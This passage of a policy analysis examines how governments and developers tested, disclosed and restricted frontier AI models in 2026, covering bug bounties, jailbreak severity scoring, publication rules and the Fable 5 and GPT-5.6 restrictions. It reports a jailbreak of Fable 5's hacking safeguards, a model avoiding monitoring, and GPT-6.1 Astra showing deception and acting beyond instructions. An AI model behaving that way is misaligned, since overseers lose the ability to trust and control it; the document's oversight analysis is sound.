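Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI launched a public bounty in March 2026 for reports of ways to misuse agents, with rewards of up to $100,000, according to Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026). However, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that the program excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks and has opened a channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. Each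 of these channels sends reports to a single developer, and confidentiality agreements like the one for GPT-5.5 may prevent a participant from warning other developers.

Developers and outsiders also disagree about which flaws are serious. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the model's protections against hacking as broken soon after its release. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed one publicly posted jailbreak, saying that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Both could be partly right, because getting past a refusal does not prove that the answer is useful to an attacker.

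Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score, because a method that anyone can read gets the maximum rating for how easily attackers can obtain it.

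A common scale would help officials decide how urgently to act on a reported flaw. One such flaw prompted the June 2026 order to Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Developers have a reason to score their own flaws low, so a government tester or another independent body should assign the final score, and the person who reported the flaw should be able to appeal.

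## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

A test produces several kinds of information, and some are much more dangerous to release than others, though officials often argue about whether to publish the whole report or keep it secret. A score of 50% on a hacking test is of very little use to an attacker, but a record of the commands used to get that score may be a working attack.

### Six levels of detail and six audiences

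A tester can disclose six things: that a test took place, the verdict, the method, the scores, the test items (the questions or practice systems) and the transcripts, which record everything the model did. The possible audiences are the developer, other agencies, allied governments, operators of infrastructure such as water and power, researchers, and the public.

Suppose a government tester finishes examining an unreleased model on 1 March, and the developer plans to release it on 15 April. The model took over a practice network modelled on a water company's in 40 of 80 attempts, above the agreed threshold of 30%. In some of those attempts, it used a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that real water companies also use. The table shows one reasonable way to share these findings.

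| | Developer | Other agencies | Allies | Operators | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | At once | At once | At once | With a warning about the flaw | At release | At release |
| Verdict | At once | At once | At once | With the warning | At release | At release |
| Method | In outline, at once | At once | At once | Not needed | At release | In outline, at release |
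| Scores | At once | At once | At once | Not needed | At release | At release |
| Test items | No | On request | By agreement | No | A few, under contract | Once the test is out of use |
| Transcripts | Extracts, at once | On request | Extracts | Only how to protect themselves | Edited, after the repair | Short extracts, after the repair |

The public has to wait until release because news of the test would reveal an unannounced product. The wait does little harm if people cannot use the model yet. But if the developer abandons the release because of the result, a rule that ties publication to release would keep the most important findings secret forever. The rule therefore needs a deadline for publication, such as six months after the test.

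The table leaves out the company that makes the remote-access program because it needs to know only about the flaw, though it should be told before anyone else. If the company takes 30 days to write a fix and the water companies take another 30 to install it, details of the attack remain dangerous until about 30 April. The tester could still publish the scores on 15 April, since they don't identify the program. In the meantime, the operators need practical advice, such as blocking outside connections to the program, which they can follow without knowing how the model found the flaw.

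### The case for publication

Publishing results lets more people find mistakes. Epoch AI could correct the sceptics' misreading of Mythos Preview's hacking results only because UK AISI and others had published scores. How much this helps depends on how many readers can check the result. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can check the HAWK attack by running code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. The AES result is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

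Tests for dangerous capabilities differ in the same way. Anyone can rerun a public hacking benchmark on an open-weight model, but few people can judge an answer about modifying a pathogen. Half a dozen specialists who see the evidence from a pathogen test in confidence might catch most of the errors that publication would reveal, as long as the tester chooses people willing to disagree with it.

Private review works less well where experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument about the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, so Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" companies' safety claims. Researchers need to see the evidence to work out a good standard.

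Publication also makes it harder for officials to ignore a result. If the tester announces that a model is above the threshold, somebody will ask what the government did about it. Legislators could apply the same pressure in private, but UK AISI's slow reply to a parliamentary committee suggests they may have trouble getting answers.

Published results also let buyers compare products. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. The comparison works well for scores but not for transcripts, because a transcript may contain instructions for an attack, whereas nobody can use crash data to attack a car.

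Finally, independent results limit what a company can claim about its own product. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. An AI developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything, for instance by reporting scores only from a version with its safeguards on. A government that publishes its own scores makes this harder, although it can be selective about which models it reports on.

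### The case for confidentiality

The most serious reason for secrecy is that true information can help people do harm if it spreads, which is called an information hazard. This is a strong reason to withhold transcripts and some methods, but a weaker one to withhold scores. Criminals might use a published ranking to choose a model, but they can test the models on the market themselves. Most hospitals have nobody to run such tests, so they would learn more from the ranking than criminals would.

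Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train on the questions. This justifies keeping the questions secret only while testers still use them. Once every new model can complete a practice network, the tester can publish most of the network's design, after removing any real, unrepaired flaws.

Testers with inside access also learn trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. A company may be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, so someone outside the company should see what it removes before publication.

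The practical argument for confidentiality is that developers may stop sharing their models if testers publish the results. American and British testers depend on voluntary access, so a company that expects bad publicity can withhold its next model. So far there is little evidence that publishing has this effect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements with the US center after it published results about their models, and three more developers signed up in May 2026, while it was still publishing. But none of the published reports seems to have prevented a major release by an American developer, so nobody knows how a company would react to one that did.

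### The joint reports of 2024 and the DeepSeek evaluations

The American and British institutes set an early example for publication when they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they published a report on each model with methods and scores. Publishing the results side by side lets readers see where the two teams disagree, which is often a sign that one of the tests has a problem.

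The reports came out after release, so customers could not read them on the first day. They are also weak evidence about whether governments can safely publish results for today's models. At the time, no model could solve UK AISI's expert hacking puzzles, so there was little dangerous information to withhold.

CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were even easier to publish. The center released them on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026, according to the references in Budd (2026). DeepSeek had given the center no secrets to protect, and anyone could download the models and repeat any test whose method and items were public.

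The center's choice of which models to report on still deserves scrutiny, because its job includes promoting American interests. Budd praises it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a buyer who reads about a security weakness in DeepSeek's models needs equally detailed results for American models to know whether switching would help. McCaslin and colleagues worry that companies report selectively, and a government that publishes only its rivals' weaknesses does the same.

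### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to continue testing and sharing its findings within the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

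The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding transcripts and some methods, but it is a poor reason to stop publishing verdicts or to withhold reports on models that anyone can download.

Before June, the center published few of its 40-odd evaluations. Most were confidential from the start, although some accounts treat all of them as published reports. NIST's list of the center's announcements, which may be incomplete, includes only four evaluations of named developers' models: the two joint reports and the two on DeepSeek. The pause therefore stopped a small number of reports, but such reports were almost the only evidence outsiders had for judging the quality of the confidential evaluations.

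Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote his letter of 26 June in response to reports of this instruction, arguing that open findings help later researchers. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents the letter as a call to resume publication, but the letter asks the officials only to allow publication "to the extent possible". That wording accepts that some findings must be secret and lets the administration decide which. A request for specific items, such as the verdict and scores for every model on sale, would have been harder to evade.

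The pause was supposed to end once officials had carried out the order. They finished the order's main product, a framework for reviewing models that is still unpublished, by 1 August. But in November ABC News reported that the center was still not publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Exceptions to the pause include the joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and the DualChem results, which Scale AI published in October. No new report by the center on an American model seems to have appeared.

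### When a reviewer sees more than the public

Evidence withheld from the public can change a reviewer's conclusions. METR read the fuller internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published a review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was probably low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

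Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave out the examples, since an account of how a model avoided monitoring could help people do the same. But someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. Even if every sentence in a summary is accurate, the summary can mislead readers when the omitted evidence mostly points in one direction.

Under the reviewers' terms, Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while it checked the review. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers cannot see reviews that companies veto, so the published ones are a biased sample.

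The same risk report also contained a misleading number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the internal indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

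METR reviewed that part of the risk report during a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. People worried about the pace of AI development might share that concern, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy.

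METR handled this about as well as an evaluator could. It had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

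Government testers could easily copy this practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states in one sentence that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The Anthropic case suggests that testers should also say whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried. Such a statement would have warned readers of the August risk report without revealing any of the examples.

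### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

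Outsiders can act on the findings even though they cannot check them. The government advises organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's standards for these methods, because the standards rely on different mathematics. An organisation can follow this advice without knowing which of its present systems is weak, although it may not know which to replace first. The companies have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Because moving early is expensive, this is better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than anything in their statement.

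The government handled the verdict less well. In their statement, the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be right if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to use today. But Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies did not say in their statement whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that protects bitcoin payments. Bitcoin's price rose briefly after the statement, then fell back the same day.

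When officials withhold the details, the public sees only their conclusion, so the agencies involved should agree on a single wording before any of them speaks. They should also say who is affected, how soon, and what those people should do. If they cannot safely answer one of these questions, they should say so, because people were left to guess when nothing was said about bitcoin.

The attacks on HAWK and simplified AES affected no system in use, so Anthropic could publish them with little risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and no single company can repair it. Replacing it may take years, and someone who has already recorded encrypted messages could still read them later. Publishing the details a few months after telling the maker, as is usual for software flaws, would therefore be too soon.

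### STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous tests

Anyone publishing the results of biological or chemical tests must also show readers how good the evidence is without teaching them anything harmful. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, offers a way to do this for benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

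The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how testers built and graded the test, how they brought out the model's ability, the model's scores, the human or other scores used for comparison, and what the testers concluded. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a test that is graded by experts and uses human scores for comparison has to meet 23.

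A hypothetical report could describe a test of 120 short-answer questions about growing viruses, written by eight virologists and given to a model with its refusals switched off. It could state that the model scored 61% on average over five runs, while experts scored 40%. It could add that the testers had decided beforehand that a score below 30% would rule out the model giving serious help. A reader could judge the strength of this evidence without learning anything about growing a virus.

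STREAM also asks for a sample question with the model's answer, which could be dangerous to publish. If so, the developer should leave it out, show it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement gives readers more than the developer's word and need not contain anything sensitive. Even a center that has stopped publishing its own reports might get permission to write such a statement.

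Some of the criteria concern how people interpreted the results. The report should state what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. Companies may find these questions the hardest to answer frankly, but the answers would be especially useful to an official deciding whether to trust a conclusion that a model is safe.

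A report can satisfy STREAM and still describe a bad test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. It also offers only preliminary guidance on trials with human volunteers. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025 and argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts improve the tests. A government tester could use the STREAM checklist for its own reports, with an allied institute as the third party.

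### When an agency would rather keep a flaw secret

A hacking test may reveal flaws in other companies' software, as in the water company example. An intelligence agency that learns of such a flaw can tell the maker or keep it for spying. The United States has a formal procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar procedure in 2018. Under both, the default is to tell the maker.

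In the American process, officials from defence, intelligence and civilian agencies consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker can repair it. They weigh this against the intelligence the flaw could provide and whether the agency could get that intelligence another way. They can also compromise, for example by advising users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

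Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals across England.

If a model found the flaw, the case for keeping it secret is weaker, because somebody with a similar model may soon find it too. If a rival has a 2% chance of discovering a flaw each month, the flaw has about a 78% chance of staying secret for a year. If capable models raise the monthly chance to 15%, that falls to about 14%. The monthly chances are invented, but UK AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that an agency should assume it has months rather than years before others find the flaw.

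The rules published in 2017 also leave a gap for AI testing, because under them agreements with companies or foreign partners may restrict what the government can disclose. A broad confidentiality clause in a testing agreement could prevent a tester from warning a software maker about a flaw that a developer's model found. The agreement should exempt flaws in other companies' products from confidentiality. It should also require the tester to tell a civilian cybersecurity agency at the same time as any intelligence agency, so that at least one body that knows about the flaw has no reason to exploit it.

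### A default rule and its exceptions

A sensible default is for the tester to publish the verdict, the scores, the exact model version and an outline of the method on the day the model goes on sale, but to withhold current test items and full transcripts. If the model is not on sale within six months, the tester should publish anyway, without the developer's name if necessary. Anyone who wants to withhold more should record what, why and until when. A reviewer outside the agency should then read the withheld material and state publicly whether it makes the model look more or less dangerous.

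There are four good reasons to depart from the default:

- **An unrepaired flaw.** The details should wait until most users have installed a repair, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. A weakness in widely used cryptography needs longer.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Even a score may reveal which answers are right, so the tester may be able to publish only that a test took place and that a second group with security clearances has checked it.
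- **Secret intelligence.** If a test copies the methods of a particular foreign group, the tester can publish the verdict without explaining how it chose the tasks.
- **Danger before release.** If the developer's staff or trusted partners are already using the model and it threatens other people, those people need a warning immediately, even if this reveals an unannounced product.

Embarrassment to the developer, the tester or the government is not a good reason to withhold findings. UK AISI staff noticed that models had attacked outsiders during the institute's own tests, and it published an account of the attacks one week later.

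## Acting on the findings: delays, limited releases and recalls

When tests found something dangerous in 2026, the responses ranged from changing a filter to cutting off all customers' access to two products. American companies and officials often improvised these responses.

### From a private fix to withdrawal

The table lists seven responses from mildest to strongest, with the evidence that would justify each and who can order it in the United States.

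| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Private fix | A flaw the developer can close quickly, with no sign that anyone is exploiting it | The developer |
| Added safeguards | Ability above the threshold, and tests showing that stronger safeguards hold | The developer |
| Repairs to exposed systems first | The model finds flaws in software that many people use | The software's makers and owners; CISA for civilian federal agencies |
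| Release to trusted partners only | An ability that helps defenders, with safeguards too weak for general release | The developer, sometimes at the government's request |
| Delay | Testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, or the model ignores its instructions | The developer, sometimes at the government's request |
| Export restriction | Foreign military or intelligence users would gain something they cannot get elsewhere | The Commerce Department |
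| Withdrawal | Serious harm is happening or likely, and nothing milder would stop it in time | The developer; no agency has a clear power to order it, though some bills would create one |

Whoever decides how to act on a finding should normally choose the mildest response that deals with the danger. If one wording of a request gets past a filter and the developer can block it in two days, withdrawing the model would take a useful tool from millions of people for little gain. If somebody has stolen the weights, a better filter won't help, and repairing exposed systems becomes urgent.

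Delaying a launch by two weeks disappoints customers, but withdrawing a model for two weeks after launch is more disruptive because it stops work that already depends on the model. The time for repairs is also limited, because attackers may have a comparable open-weight model within about half a year.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"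 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to selected organisations and that paying customers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking functions.

The threshold existed before the test result, so OpenAI did not have to invent a rule under pressure. But the result was only part of the reason for the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused the training of new models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

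### Four decisions from 2026

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 (June) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Could find and exploit unknown software flaws | A way past Fable 5's hacking safeguards | "Mythos-like" ability | Deception and going beyond instructions |
| Source | Anthropic | Amazon researchers | OpenAI's tests and previews for officials | OpenAI's tests |
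| Decision-maker | Anthropic | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | None needed | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None; a request | None needed |
| Time taken | Limited from the first day; a public version followed in nine weeks | About a day from tip to order; 18 days until Commerce lifted it | 13 days of limited access | Announced before a planned October launch |
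| What the public was told | The danger and the partner program | Anthropic's account; the government did not publish its order | OpenAI's account of the request | A short statement after a newspaper report |
| Outcome | Partners searched their own software for flaws | Both models went offline, then returned with a new filter on Fable 5 | General release on 9 July | No release |

#### Mythos Preview

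Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown flaws, even in code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks. A limited release suited this finding because software owners could use the same ability to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. UK AISI's results that month also gave outsiders some evidence for checking the company's claim.

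A company that describes its product as dangerous can face consequences. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued after the June order that Anthropic had given the government its case by presenting its model as a munition. This criticism is a little unfair, because staying silent about the model's ability would have left the owners of vulnerable software unprepared.

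#### What Anthropic said about the June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the company received an order to stop any foreign national from using either version.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's export restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users that evening.

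The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it described as narrow. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account, naming Amazon's researchers as the source of the report. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which, if correct, means the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

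Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government's response was out of proportion, although Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the restrictions.

#### What officials confirmed

Officials said little on the record. One confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters saw a copy, and its story, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes Lutnick's stated fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter required a licence for exports and threatened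 criminal and civil penalties.

Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. However, customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and experts doubted that the rules cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the order's legal basis "very shaky" and questioned whether the order could survive a free-speech challenge.

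Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent American companies private letters about selling chips to particular buyers in China. Restricting a product for all foreigners was a much broader measure.

#### What was reported about the tip

Amazon never confirmed that it had warned the government. The most detailed account, Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), cites two people familiar with Amazon. It reports that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds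 that at least five other companies called officials.

Fortune (2026) relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the warning came partly from an official request. Fortune also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would be a much better reason to act quickly. Both reports rest on unnamed sources.

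The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. It is also unclear whether the government approved the release before launch. One person close to the company told Reuters that it had, while another told Axios only that it had not objected.

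The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being its main reason. It got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which deliberately had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, amid a dispute over who those partners were.

#### How access returned

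Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Several agencies had a say. Axios had reported a few days earlier that the Pentagon and the NSA still needed to agree.

The main technical change was a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI found the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the danger justified a worldwide restriction.

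Lutnick also obtained promises from Anthropic to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

#### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" ability prompted the request.

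OpenAI's own finding was less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version found flaws in two web browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below its critical level. The two descriptions are compatible, but without a shared threshold nobody could say whether the result called for a limited release.

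Accounts of the government's role also vary. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz. About 20 companies had access at launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

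CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general sale on 9 July. The restriction may have delayed the release by less than 13 days, since OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human red-teaming anyway. The public never learned which result allowed the restriction to end.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its September decision without any known government request. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back. It had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful but becomes a problem when the model continues with something nobody authorised.

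Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model, whereas Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company confirmed its decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI is outsiders' only source for the findings, but they are fairly credible because a company seldom benefits from cancelling a major product.

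A model can still be dangerous after its release is cancelled. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, mainly involved an unreleased model. A decision to shelve a model should therefore state which staff may still run it, for what purpose and under what supervision.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure. After consulting security agencies, it added about 40 American software companies. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

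The trouble started when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, according to a source close to Anthropic. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

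Giving more partners access to a model protects more systems but also gives thieves more places to try. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider use the model. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then about 6% with 12 partners and about 55% with 160. The 0.5% figure is hypothetical, and partners' security varies, but expanding access more than tenfold raises the risk enough to require a new decision by the developer.

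The government has since taken a larger part in choosing who gets access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June let him change the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported, and left foreign partners waiting. In July, CNBC reported that all such partner lists would need government approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays that report and a White House official's reply that participation is voluntary.

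Officials know more than developers about foreign ownership and espionage, so they should be able to object to a partner on those grounds. They are less able to judge who can repair software fastest, and if they approve customers one by one, they can easily use that power to reward friends. Rejected applicants should therefore get a reason and a chance to respond.

The selection criteria can be public even if some partners' names are not. The most useful partners maintain software that many others depend on, have people who can repair it quickly, and can keep the model secure. A volunteer project whose code runs in millions of devices should rank above a large retailer that only wants to check its own website. If the volunteers need help keeping the model secure, the developer could let them use it on the developer's computers.

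### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Critics from very different positions have compared the arrangement to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in August that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, described the arrangement as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. It adds that critics see no published criteria or appeal process, which would let officials favour some companies over others.

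The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects less to government oversight than to the lack of accountability. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it argues that developers can apparently release a model over officials' objections but know that they may face retaliation. It cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. It also warns that developers could lobby the president directly. It wants Congress to set testing standards and clearly assign responsibility, which is more formal regulation than Thierer would want.

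When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited Executive Order 14409, which Axios summarised as barring mandatory licensing.

That reply is right about the order but leaves out other laws. Section 3(c), the clause on licensing, does not remove powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, and Lutnick used one of them ten days after the president signed the order. He also announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That wording is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody grants approval.

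A licence is permission that a company needs before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. The June order fits this definition, since it required an export licence and threatened prosecution. The GPT-5.6 request was not a licence requirement, because OpenAI could legally have refused it. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to its competitor Anthropic. Officials say they asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and the order followed within hours of its refusal.

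Most models do not need government permission, so the evidence does not fully support the critics' strongest claim. But in June 2026, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos had good reason to think the model needed it. An administration official told Axios that any model at that level or above would have to go through the government.

Officials have a reasonable defence for what they did. The order's review framework was not due until August, the models were already good at hacking, and waiting for Congress could have taken years. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step but opposed them as a permanent system. The defence weakens with time, because officials who improvise in June can write down the rules by autumn. Investors in both companies have also complained about the uncertainty. Mark Pincus said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that he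 supports clear regulation but it is hard to build with "a moving target".

### A procedure for deciding

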